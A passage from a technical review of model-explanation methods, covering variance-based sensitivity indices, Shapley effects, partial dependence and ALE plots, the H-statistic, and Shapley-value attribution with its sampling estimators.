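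*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) instead changes the decomposition so that each term must be uncorrelated only with the terms for smaller groups of the same features. This requires a joint density that never falls below a fixed fraction of the density under independence. Owen and Prieur object that even correlated normal features fail this condition, as does any domain with a forbidden region, such as x1 ≤ x2. They also object that a feature's importance can be negative, which would rank it below a feature that f doesn't use. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) obtains a decomposition from two assumptions weaker than independence. One of them still rules out the duplicated measurement, because neither feature may be a function of the other.

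### Shapley effects

In 2014, Art Owen proposed using the Shapley value, defined in a later section, to divide the variance among independent inputs. In *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) studied the measure for dependent inputs and named it the Shapley effect. Owen and Prieur then argued that the Shapley effect removes the conceptual problems of the ANOVA-based measures.

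The value of a coalition S is the variance that its features explain, Var(E[f(x) | xS]). The Shapley effect of feature j is the increase in explained variance when feature j becomes known, averaged over all orders in which the features can be learned one at a time and divided here by the total variance.

When the features are independent, Shapley effects split each interaction's variance equally among the features involved. In the product model with ranges from 0 to 1, each feature gets 3/7 plus half of 1/7, which is 1/2. With ranges from −1 to 1, the interaction accounts for all the variance, so each feature again gets 1/2. The two Shapley effects always add up to 1, but they are the same in both cases, even though the features act mostly alone in the first and only together in the second. Iooss and Prieur therefore consider Shapley effects suitable for finding inputs that can be held constant,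 but not for deciding which input to measure more precisely.

Explained variance can't fall when another feature becomes known, so Shapley effects are never negative. They add up to 1 for any distribution with a finite, nonzero output variance, even when the features are dependent. They also remain well defined when some combinations of features are impossible. Owen and Prieur give the example of a sea turtle's weight as a function of two yes/no features, whether the turtle is male and whether it is carrying eggs. Shapley effects depend only on average weights within groups of turtles that exist, so they avoid the egg-carrying males that the design with mixed columns would create.

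The table compares the three measures for standard normal features with correlation 0.5. The first number in each cell is for x1.

| Function | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x1 · x2 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| x1 | 1, 0.25 | 0.75, 0 | 0.875, 0.125 |

In the last row, f ignores x2, but x2 still receives an eighth of the variance. Through its correlation with x1, x2 explains a share ρ² of the variance if it becomes known first and adds nothing if it becomes known second. The average is ρ²/2, which Iooss and Prieur derive, as do Owen and Prieur. At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature gets 0.405 of the variance. A lender whose model never reads an applicant's postcode could find a large share of the variance credited to postcode because postcode predicts income.

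This credit makes sense for predicting the model's output, but it is wrong for auditing what the model computes. For an audit, the total index of 0 looks better, but the total index can miss features that the model uses. With the duplicated measurement, f = ½x1 + ½x2 uses both features, yet both total indices are 0 because each feature is redundant once the other is known.

The functions f = x1, f = x2 and f = ½x1 + ½x2 give identical outputs on every record in that dataset. For all three, each feature has a first-order index of 1, a total index of 0 and a Shapley effect of ½. No measure based only on the joint distribution of inputs and outputs can distinguish these functions, because they differ only on off-distribution inputs such as (2, 0).

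*Importance measures with dependent inputs* (Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon, 2025) presents Shapley effects and a newer alternative, proportional marginal effects. With two features, the newer method divides the variance in proportion to their total indices, so for f = x1 the unused x2 gets none of it as long as the two features are not perfectly correlated.

Correlation doesn't always pull Shapley effects closer together. For normal features and the function f = exp(2x1 + x2), Owen and Prieur's formula gives x1 a share of 0.68 when the features are uncorrelated, 0.71 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.53 at 0.99. A Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total Sobol' indices when features are independent, but it can fall outside that range when they are dependent. In Iooss and Prieur's counterexample, f = x1 + x2x3 with x1 and x3 correlated, x3 has first-order and total indices of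 0.25 but a Shapley effect of 0.29 at a correlation of about 0.71. Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, points out that the derivative-based upper bounds on total indices also fail under dependence, and looks for inequalities to replace them.

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, so exact Shapley effects require a lot of computation. Song and colleagues therefore estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reduces the computation for d features from the order of d! · d steps to 2^d, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten features. Each step can take many model runs. Iooss and Prieur used 730,000 runs for a test function with only three inputs. They also tried emulators trained on 50, 100 and 200 runs of that function. The estimates were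 satisfactory with 200 runs, where the emulator was almost perfect, but deteriorated quickly with fewer.

When features are dependent, the analyst also has to draw some of them from their distribution given the values of others. A formula gives these conditional distributions when the features are normally distributed, but with a dataset the analyst has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates carry over into each feature's share of the variance.

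### Skewed outputs and single predictions

Variance squares deviations from the mean, so rare large outputs can dominate it. Suppose that f = x1 + 100x2, where x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and x2 is independent of x1 and equals 1 in one case out of 1,000 and 0 otherwise. Then x2 accounts for 99% of the variance, although in 999 cases out of 1,000 the output varies only with x1. The 99% figure may be a fair summary for an insurer worried about large losses, but it would be a poor guide to ordinary cases.

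The variance may not answer the user's question. An engineer, for example, often cares only whether the output exceeds a limit. If the output of the product model with ranges from 0 to 1 is replaced by 1 when x1x2 exceeds 0.9 and by 0 otherwise, each first-order index falls from 43% to about 6%, and the interaction's share rises from 14% to 87%. This happens because the output exceeds the limit only when both features are high. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) adapts Shapley effects to questions of this kind. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) also describes versions that measure changes in the whole output distribution instead of its variance.

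None of these shares applies to a single prediction. Borgonovo and colleagues use insurance pricing to show that the features that matter most for one policyholder's premium can differ from those that matter most across the portfolio. Learning one person's value of feature j shifts the expected output, and they show that the average of the squared shifts over the population is the numerator of the first-order index. A large index can therefore come from moderate shifts for everyone or from very large shifts for a few people. In the rare-event example, the event's absence shifts the expected output by only −0.1 for almost everyone, while x1 can shift it by up to 0.5 in either direction.

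Squaring also removes the sign, so f = x1 and f = −x1 have the same indices. Only the one-feature function fj shows the direction of a feature's effect and any curvature in it.

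## Averaging over the other features: partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A plot of the average prediction against one feature shows whether the output rises or falls with that feature, and where it curves. Friedman (2001) proposed such a plot in *Greedy Function Approximation* and called it partial dependence. When the features are independent, the curve is the one-feature function fj from the functional ANOVA plus the constant f0. Statisticians have proposed other averages for dependent features, and these can give very different curves for the same model.

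### Partial dependence and individual curves

To compute partial dependence for feature j, the analyst needs the model and n records of input data, but no outcomes.

1. They choose a grid of values for feature j.
2. For each grid value v, they overwrite feature j with v in every record and leave the other features as they are.
3. They average the n predictions.

As a formula, where x(i)₋j is record i without feature j,

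PDj(v) = (1/n) Σi f(v, x(i)₋j).

In the product model with independent inputs between 0 and 1, setting x1 to v makes each prediction v times the record's x2. The average of x2 is ½, so the curve for x1 is x1/2.

A grid of K values requires K · n evaluations of f. For decision trees, Friedman gives a shortcut that uses only the tree. At a split on the plotted feature, the calculation follows the branch that v falls into. At any other split, it follows both branches, weighted by the fraction of training records that went each way. When features are dependent, the shortcut can give a different curve from the formula, because the fractions below a split on the plotted feature come only from the records on that side of the split.

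In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) plot the n curves separately and call them individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve shows f(v, x(i)₋j) for one record as v changes, and partial dependence is the average of these curves. In the product model, each curve is a straight line through the origin with a slope equal to the record's x2.

### Cancellation

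If the two inputs are independent and range from −1 to 1, the individual curves have slopes from −1 to 1. These curves average to zero, so the partial dependence of x1 is flat at zero, just as its first-order Sobol' index was zero. A feature that f ignores also has a flat partial dependence curve, but all its individual curves are flat too.

Friedman writes that partial dependence completely describes a feature's effect when f is a function of that feature multiplied by a function of the others. The curve then has the right shape, scaled by the average of the second function. But if that average is zero, as in the product model, the curve is flat and the claim fails.

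Individual curves show the cancellation, but *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising interactions, notes that they overlap badly when there are many records. Goldstein and colleagues offer a centred version, which shifts the curves so that they meet at one point, and a derivative version, which plots their slopes. For the product model, each record's slope plots as a horizontal line at its x2 value.

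Individual curves show that a feature's effect varies, but not which other feature is responsible. An analyst can look for that feature by plotting the partial dependence of two features together as a surface. Friedman did this for a model that predicts the titanium content of garnets from their other chemistry, using data on 13,317 stones. Gallium and zirconium each had hardly any effect on the prediction when the other was at its lowest, and a stronger effect as the other increased. The product model behaves the same way between 0 and 1.

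### Conditional means and accumulated local effects

A conditional-mean plot, or M plot, averages predictions only over records whose feature j is close to v:

Mj(v) = E[f(x) | xj = v].

To estimate the conditional mean, the analyst needs records from the joint distribution and has to decide how close a record's feature value must be to the chosen value for the record to be included in the average. With independent features, the conditional mean equals partial dependence. If instead x1 = x2 in every record, the conditional mean for the product model is x1².

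The weakness of this plot is easiest to see in an additive model. For f = x1 + x2 with x1 = x2, the conditional mean for x1 is 2x1, although raising x1 by one unit adds only 1 to the output. For f = x2 with the same inputs, the curve for x1 has slope 1, although f does not depend on x1. Friedman rejected conditional means for this reason, and Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, knows of no scientific recommendation in their favour. Conditional means correctly show how average predictions differ between groups of records, but they do not isolate the effect of x1 on f.

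Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. (A revised version, with Zhu as co-author, followed in 2020.) His accumulated local effects, or ALE, add up the average slope among records near each value z, from the bottom of the feature's range to v:

ALEj(v) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xj | xj = z] dz − constant.

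The estimate doesn't require derivatives, so it also works for trees.

1. The analyst divides the feature's range into K intervals, usually with equal numbers of records in each.
2. For every record, they evaluate f with feature j at the upper and lower ends of the record's interval, keep the other features fixed, and take the difference.
3. They average these differences within each interval.
4. They add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one containing v.
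5. They subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero over the data.

For f = x1 + x2, both evaluations in each difference use the same x2, so x2 cancels and the ALE curve for x1 has the correct slope of 1. In the product model with x1 = x2 between 0 and 1, the average slope at x1 = z is z, and accumulating these slopes gives x1²/2 before centring.

The table shows the curves for x1 in the product model.

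| Inputs | Slopes of individual curves | Partial dependence | Conditional mean | ALE, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | x1/2 | x1/2 | x1/2 |
| Independent, −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = x2, 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | x1/2 | x1² | x1²/2 |
| x1 = x2, −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 | x1² | x1²/2 |

ALE also averages, so the effects still cancel in the second row. In the last two rows, the output for a record with x1 = x2 = x is x². The two features' ALE curves add up to x², apart from the constant, while their conditional means add up to 2x².

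### The extrapolation problem

Computing the partial dependence at x1 = 1 in the third row requires evaluating f at inputs such as (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), which never occur. The product model has definite outputs there, but a model trained on these records might equally have learned x1² or x2², which match x1x2 on every record. The partial dependence of x1 would then be x1² or a constant 1/3 instead of x1/2, so the training data don't determine which of the three curves the analyst sees.

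Apley shows that the same thing happens when features are only nearly equal. He generated 200 records along the line x1 = x2, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each feature, and set the outcome to x1 + x2². At x1 = 0.3, x2 lies between about 0.16 and 0.44 in 95% of cases, but partial dependence averages over the whole range of x2. Apley fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, which greatly overestimated the outcome where x1 is small and x2 is large, so its partial dependence was much too high at small values of x1. The ALE curves were close to the true linear and quadratic effects.

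He then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 new datasets. The ALE curves were accurate every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Yet the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in cross-validation, about as much as was possible given the noise. A model can therefore predict ordinary records accurately and still produce an unreliable partial dependence plot.

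*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) extends the criticism to permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across the records and measures how much the model's error rises. If a model uses sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy means it must make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. A revised version of the paper appeared as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021).

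In Hooker and Mentch's main simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features x1 to x5 all have weight 1, and x9 has weight 1.2. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models on 2,000 records at a time. When the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them in line with their weights. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked these two above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9. The linear models kept the correct order. Shuffling creates the same unlikely inputs for every model, so correlation alone can't explain the error. The error also requires a flexible model, whose outputs far from the data can be almost anything.

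A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 has no effect but has a 0.9 correlation with x1. Near the diagonal where the records lie, the forests' predictions depended only on x1. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also depended on x2. Each tree's prediction in an empty corner is an average of records from one end of the diagonal or the other, and in some trees it is the end that matches x2. The predictions of neural networks trained on such data instead differed most from one network to another in those corners.

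In a variant with more data, up to 5,000 records, the overstatement disappeared at weak correlations but not at strong ones. These simulations use very little noise and only one correlated pair of features, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the usual size of the error.

Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the feature's new values from its distribution given the other features, or retraining the model without the feature. Both require fitting at least one more model. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining. But retraining changes the question, as it did with the duplicated measurement, so the disagreement doesn't by itself show that the permutation ranking was wrong.

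### The case for partial dependence

*Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) Plot*, a chapter of Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, overgeneralizes when it warns against trusting partial dependence plots if features are correlated. Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the partial dependence curve is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, however correlated the features are.

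Partial dependence is also a correct average of the model's outputs, even where there are no data. Apley's tree returns high values when x1 is small and x2 is large, so the resulting curve describes the tree correctly. He counts it as wrong because he compares it with x1 + x2², the rule that generated the outcomes. Such a curve can help a lender's auditor see how the model would treat an applicant unlike any in the training data, but it would mislead someone who uses the model to learn how income relates to default.

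Grömping separates two objections to partial dependence that critics often merge. The first is that some of the feature combinations it averages over are impossible or nearly so, such as a person two metres tall who weighs less than 50 kg. The second is that others are possible but missing from the training data, so a flexible model predicts them badly. A model with the right structure, such as a correctly specified regression, can predict these possible combinations well, and partial dependence is then accurate.

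In practice, a partial dependence curve mixes predictions the data support with predictions they don't, and the reader can't tell which are which. Hooker and Mentch draw each record's individual curve as a solid line only over the feature values plausible for that record. Finding those values requires an estimate of the feature's distribution given the others. They warn against averaging only the solid parts, because the average would attribute changes due to another feature, x2, to the plotted feature, x1, as a conditional-mean plot does.

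### The costs of accumulated local effects

ALE takes 2n evaluations of f for one feature, however many intervals there are. Partial dependence with a grid of 50 values takes 50n, which is 25 times as many. For a pair of features, with 50 values for each, partial dependence takes 625 times as many evaluations as ALE.

Wide intervals blur the curve and move records further from their observed values, while narrow ones contain few records and give noisy averages. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, add that errors build up as the differences accumulate, that the curve is sensitive near sudden changes in slope, and that it doesn't extend beyond the observed range. If a feature has unordered categories, such as occupation, analysts must give them an artificial order before accumulating differences across them.

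ALE reduces extrapolation but doesn't eliminate it. The functions x1x2, x1² and x2² are identical on records where x1 = x2, but their ALE curves for x1 are x1²/2, x1² and a flat line, respectively. The curves differ because ALE changes x1 while holding x2 fixed, and even the smallest change leaves the line x1 = x2. If two features are always equal in the data, no choice of intervals can separate their effects.

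An ALE curve is also easy to misread across a wide range of a feature's values. In the third row of the table, the curve rises by 0.5 between x1 = 0 and x1 = 1, but for a record with x2 = 0.1, moving x1 from 0 to 1 adds only 0.1 to the output. The curve is estimated from records with low x2 at its left end and high x2 at its right end, so its total rise may not match the change for any single record.

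Grömping gives exact curves for f = 200 + x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.1x1x2. Both features are normally distributed, x1 with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x2 with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. For any fixed x1, the output is linear in x2.

| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Slope of partial dependence for x2 | Slope of ALE at x2 = 40 | Slope of ALE at x2 = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
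| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The model is the same in every row. The ALE curve bends because the typical x1 changes along the horizontal axis, but a reader could easily conclude that f is curved in x2.

Apley considers such a bend defensible. For the product model with standard normal features and correlation ρ, partial dependence is flat at zero and ALE is ρ(x1² − 1)/2. (His 2016 text omits the division by 2 that his definition implies.) If ρ is large and positive, raising x1 usually increases the output where x1 is positive and decreases it where x1 is negative, so the U-shape describes the records better than a flat line. He also calls the debate "largely academic", since nobody should interpret the one-feature curves alone when the interaction is strong.

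Grömping therefore proposes the stratified partial dependence plot, in which the analyst divides the records into groups by the value of a correlated feature and draws a separate curve for each group. This shows the interaction and can also reduce the distortion caused by strong correlations.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, use partial dependence to measure interactions. If x1 and x2 don't interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate curves, once each is shifted to average zero. The H-statistic measures the departure from that sum:

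H² = Σi [PD12(x(i)) − PD1(x(i)) − PD2(x(i))]² / Σi PD12(x(i))².

Another version compares one feature with all the others together. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes it as the fraction of the output's variance that the additive effects don't capture.

For the product model with independent inputs, H² equals the interaction's share of the variance from the previous section. When both inputs range from −1 to 1, that share is 1, so H² detects the interaction even though its effects average out and leave both partial dependence curves flat.

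Dependence between the features changes H². If x1 and x2 are equal and range from 0 to 1, it falls from 1/7 to 1/16. H² can also exceed 1, because it is computed partly from off-distribution inputs. For f = (x1 − x2)² on nearly equal features, the output hardly varies over the records, but the separate curves for x1 and x2 vary much more, so H² becomes very large.

A flexible model can also pick up interactions from noise alone, so a positive H² doesn't show that the features interact in the process behind the data. Friedman and Popescu therefore generate artificial datasets without interactions, train a new model on each, and check whether the original H² is unusually large compared with the values from these models. Unlike partial dependence, this test requires outcomes and repeated training.

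### Work from 2025 and 2026

Fumagalli and colleagues recently placed averaging over marginal and conditional distributions in one framework with the Shapley value. For a coalition of one feature, the marginal version gives the partial dependence at the input being explained, and the conditional version gives the conditional mean there.

In engineering, an emulator makes it practical to draw partial dependence and individual curves for a slow simulator. Saves and colleagues compare the explanations from several emulators with one another and with the simulator, and use disagreements to decide where to run the simulator next. This partly solves the extrapolation problem for simulators, because engineers can run them at inputs that were missing from the training data. The same solution isn't available to a bank modeling loan repayment, since it can't collect repayment records for hypothetical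 applicants.

NObSP, the method of Caicedo and colleagues, computes the curves from a neural network's internal activations. It relies on the network's last layer being linear, as it is in many networks. The analyst passes each feature through the network alone, with the others set to zero or another baseline, and records the activations just before the last layer. A projection then splits the predictions into one curve per feature and a remainder for interactions. On a synthetic test with known component functions, NObSP scored 0.989 for how well its curves matched those functions, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and 0.922 for Integrated Gradients. These figures don't compare NObSP with partial dependence or ALE.

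Caicedo and colleagues also claim that their method avoids the unlikely combinations of feature values that partial dependence requires. Whether it does depends on the baseline, because an input with one feature at its real value and all the others at zero can also be far from the training data.

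## The Shapley value as a rule for dividing a prediction

Partial dependence and ALE curves show how predictions change with a feature, but they don't divide a single prediction among the features. A lender explaining one applicant's score may want such a division, with one number per feature and a total that matches the score. Game theorists had already studied the similar problem of how much each person should receive when several people earn a profit together. Lloyd Shapley proposed an answer in 1953, and many methods for dividing predictions now use it.

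### Coalitions and orders of arrival

A cooperative game is a set of players and a value function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), the players are a company's employees, and v(S) is the company's profit when only the employees in S come to work. When the game is a prediction, the players are the features, and v(S) is usually the model's output when only the features in S are known. The next two sections cover several ways to define that output. The examples here use a simple one, which sets absent features to 0.

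Suppose f = x1 + x2x3 and the explained input is (1, 1, 1), so the output is 2. Starting from (0, 0, 0), we change the features to 1 one at a time and credit each with its marginal contribution, the resulting change in output. x1 always adds 1. x2 and x3 add nothing until both are 1, so whichever of the two changes later gets a credit of 1.

| Order of arrival | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Credit to x3 |
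|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The average over all orders is the Shapley value. With D as the set of all d features and |S| as the number of features in S, the formula for feature j is

φj = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

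where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain feature j. The weight in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before feature j. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. In the example, x2 adds 1 when it joins {x3} or {x1, x3}, so its value is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Here, "at random" means that every coalition size from 0 to d − 1 is equally likely, and that all coalitions of the same size are equally likely. Flipping a coin to include or exclude each of the other players would give different weights, since it would rarely produce very small or very large coalitions.

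Political scientists use the same calculation to measure voting power. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes win. If one party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each, the large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it arrives third or fourth of six, so its value is 1/3, close to its share of seats. But if two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each, every one-seat party gets 1/10, because each large party needs small partners to win without the other. A feature's credit can likewise be much larger than the change it makes alone.

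### The four properties and the uniqueness theorem

Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that has four properties for every game.

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to v(D) − v(∅), the value of the full coalition minus that of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same payoff.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
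- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two others, each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs in those two, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies every payoff by it. (Shapley's theorem needs only the part about sums, which is called additivity.)

The theorem is easiest to prove with Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend m(S) is the part of v(S) that remains after subtracting v(∅) and the dividends of all smaller coalitions within S. For a pair, this gives

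m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

In the example, m({x1}) = 1, m({x2, x3}) = 1 and all other dividends are zero.

Apart from the constant v(∅), any game is therefore a sum of simple games, one for each coalition S, that pay m(S) if all members of S are present and nothing otherwise. In such a game, every player outside S is a dummy and gets nothing. The members of S are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal payoffs, and by efficiency each payoff is m(S)/|S|. By linearity, a player's payoff in the original game is the sum of these amounts:

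φj = Σ m(S)/|S|, over all coalitions S that contain feature j.

This is the Shapley value again. It gives x1 its own dividend of 1 and splits the dividend of {x2, x3} equally.

Fumagalli and colleagues connect the Shapley value to the functional ANOVA by proving that each dividend is the corresponding ANOVA term evaluated at the explained input. The product model x1x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), had four terms of 0.25 each. The Shapley value gives each feature its own term plus half the interaction term, for a total of 0.375. The two Shapley values sum to 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is the output at the baseline.

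Of the four properties, Serrano thinks additivity has the least normative content, since it mainly keeps the calculation simple. In 1985, H. P. Young replaced additivity and the dummy property with the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. He showed that the Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry.

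Symmetry is harder to drop. The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the best-known version for machine learning, claimed that symmetry follows from its other axioms. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample. If the features always arrive in the order x1, x2, x3, the other axioms hold, but x3 gets all the credit for the product x1x2x3.

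### Properties of v are not properties of f

All four properties concern v, which the analyst must choose because a trained model does not define one. Sundararajan and Najmi show how a property can hold for v but not for the model f. Let f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The value 2 occurs in 10% of records for x1 and 60% for x2. If v(S) averages f over the absent features, the attributions at (2, 2) are 0.9 for x1 and 0.4 for x2. The two features are interchangeable in f but not in v, because a value of 2 is rarer for x1.

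The dummy property can fail in the same way. The Shapley effects of f = x1 gave part of the variance to x2, which is correlated with x1 but does not appear in f. Similarly, x2 can receive part of a single prediction when v is the conditional expectation. The theorem still holds, because x2 is not a dummy in v.

The uniqueness theorem therefore determines one attribution for each v, but the same model can have different attributions under different choices of v. Citing the theorem to support a particular explanation also requires a separate justification for the choice of v.

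### Interaction indices

The function x1 + x2x3 and the additive function x1 + ½x2 + ½x3 have the same attribution, (1, 1/2, 1/2), but setting x2 alone to 0 lowers the first output by 1 and the second by only 0.5. The Shapley value doesn't reflect this difference because it reduces 2^d coalition values to d numbers.

An interaction index gives pairs or larger groups numbers of their own. The Shapley interaction index for features i and j starts from the extra output they produce together when the features in a coalition T are already present:

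v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

It then averages this quantity over all coalitions T of the other features, again with every size equally likely. For x1 + x2x3, the index is 1 for x2 and x3 and 0 for the other two pairs, so the index distinguishes this function from the additive function that resembles it.

For x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), the index is 1/2 for each of the three pairs, because two features have a joint effect only when the third is present. These values add up to 1.5, but the output is only 1. One common correction restores the total by giving each single feature −1/6, which is odd because no feature ever lowers the output in this game. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0. The corrected index and the Shapley–Taylor index both account for the whole output, so efficiency alone doesn't determine how to describe a three-way interaction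 in terms of pairs.

### Alone, averaged over coalitions or added last

Fumagalli and colleagues note that many existing methods use the same kind of game but measure a feature's effect in it differently. A feature's pure effect is what it adds to the empty coalition. Its full effect is what it adds when all the other features are already present. The Shapley value, which they call a partial effect, lies conceptually between the two. The table shows all three for x1 + x2x3.

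| Effect of feature j | Formula | Share of each dividend involving feature j | Values for x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | v({j}) − v(∅) | Only m({j}) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Partial | Shapley value | m(S)/\|S\| | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Full | v(D) − v(D without j) | All of m(S) | 1, 1, 1 |

The pure effects add up to 1 because they leave out the joint term, and the full effects add up to 3 because they count it twice. Only the partial effects add up to the output of 2.

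If v is the marginal expectation, a feature's pure effect is the height of its partial dependence curve at the explained value, minus the average output. If v uses a baseline, a feature's full effect is the change in output from replacing only that feature with its baseline value, a method called occlusion. A partial dependence plot can therefore show almost no effect for a feature whose occlusion changes the output greatly, even when both calculations are correct.

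The same classification applies to games about a whole population. If v(S) is the variance explained by the features in S and the features are independent, the first-order Sobol' index is a pure effect, the Shapley effect is a partial effect and the total Sobol' index is a full effect. Fumagalli and colleagues analysed a model of Californian house prices this way and found that median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

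They also explained a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which was about 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.54 for the baseline. The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value, because it had strong positive second-order interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". An analyst who reported only one of these numbers could get the direction of the word's influence wrong, depending on the question.

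Computing a feature's pure or full effect requires only two values of v. If the two effects differ, the feature takes part in an interaction, but it may also take part in one when they are equal. For x1x2 − x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), x1 has a pure effect of 0, and its full effect is also 0 because its two interactions cancel. Its Shapley value is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, which is outside the range of the two effects. This can't happen to the variance shares of independent features, because their dividends are never negative.

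### Sampling the coalitions

As with Shapley effects, an exact calculation needs v for all 2^d coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. If v is an average over 100 records, each coalition takes 100 evaluations of f. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm that works for every game is unlikely to exist.

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random sample of them.

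1. The analyst draws a random order of the features.
2. Starting from the empty coalition, they add the features in that order and compute v after each one.
3. They credit each feature with the change it causes.
4. They repeat this for many orders and average the credits.

The credits in each order add up to v(D) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy efficiency no matter how few orders the analyst draws. In the example, x1 gets 1 in every order, so one order is enough to find its exact Shapley value. x2's credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.05 after 100 orders. Adaptive versions therefore use more evaluations for features whose credits vary.

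Another improvement is to follow each order with its reverse. If x2 arrives before x3 in one, it arrives after x3 in the other, so the average is exactly 1/2 after just two orders. This method gives the exact values for any game in which the features interact only in pairs. It fails for x1x2x3, where an order and its reverse give 1/2 each to the first and last features and nothing to the middle one.

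### KernelSHAP and its polynomial extension

KernelSHAP uses the fact that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. It approximates v(S) by a constant plus one coefficient for each feature in S. The fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions, and every other coalition has the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights, a least-squares fit to all coalitions returns the Shapley values as its coefficients. In practice, KernelSHAP fits a random sample of coalitions.

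The linear function's coefficients can equal the Shapley values even when the function fits v poorly. In the example, the coefficients are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, but the fitted function is off by 1/2 for four of the eight coalitions. For instance, it gives x2 alone a value of 1/2, when the true value is 0. KernelSHAP's coefficients are therefore unreliable for predicting what happens when a particular set of features is removed.

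Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on tree-based models for three datasets. With 10 and 79 features, KernelSHAP was the fastest to approach the exact values when it sampled each coalition together with its complement. With 280 features, adaptive methods did best. Adding 100 irrelevant features to the smallest dataset also affected the adaptive methods least, probably because they soon stop using model evaluations on features that contribute nothing.

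In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add terms for pairs or triples of features to the regression and divide each fitted term equally among its features. They prove that KernelSHAP with complementary coalitions already gives the same estimates as PolySHAP with terms for all pairs of features, provided there are enough samples to fit both. This explains why pairing coalitions this way, which practitioners had adopted because it worked, improves accuracy so much.

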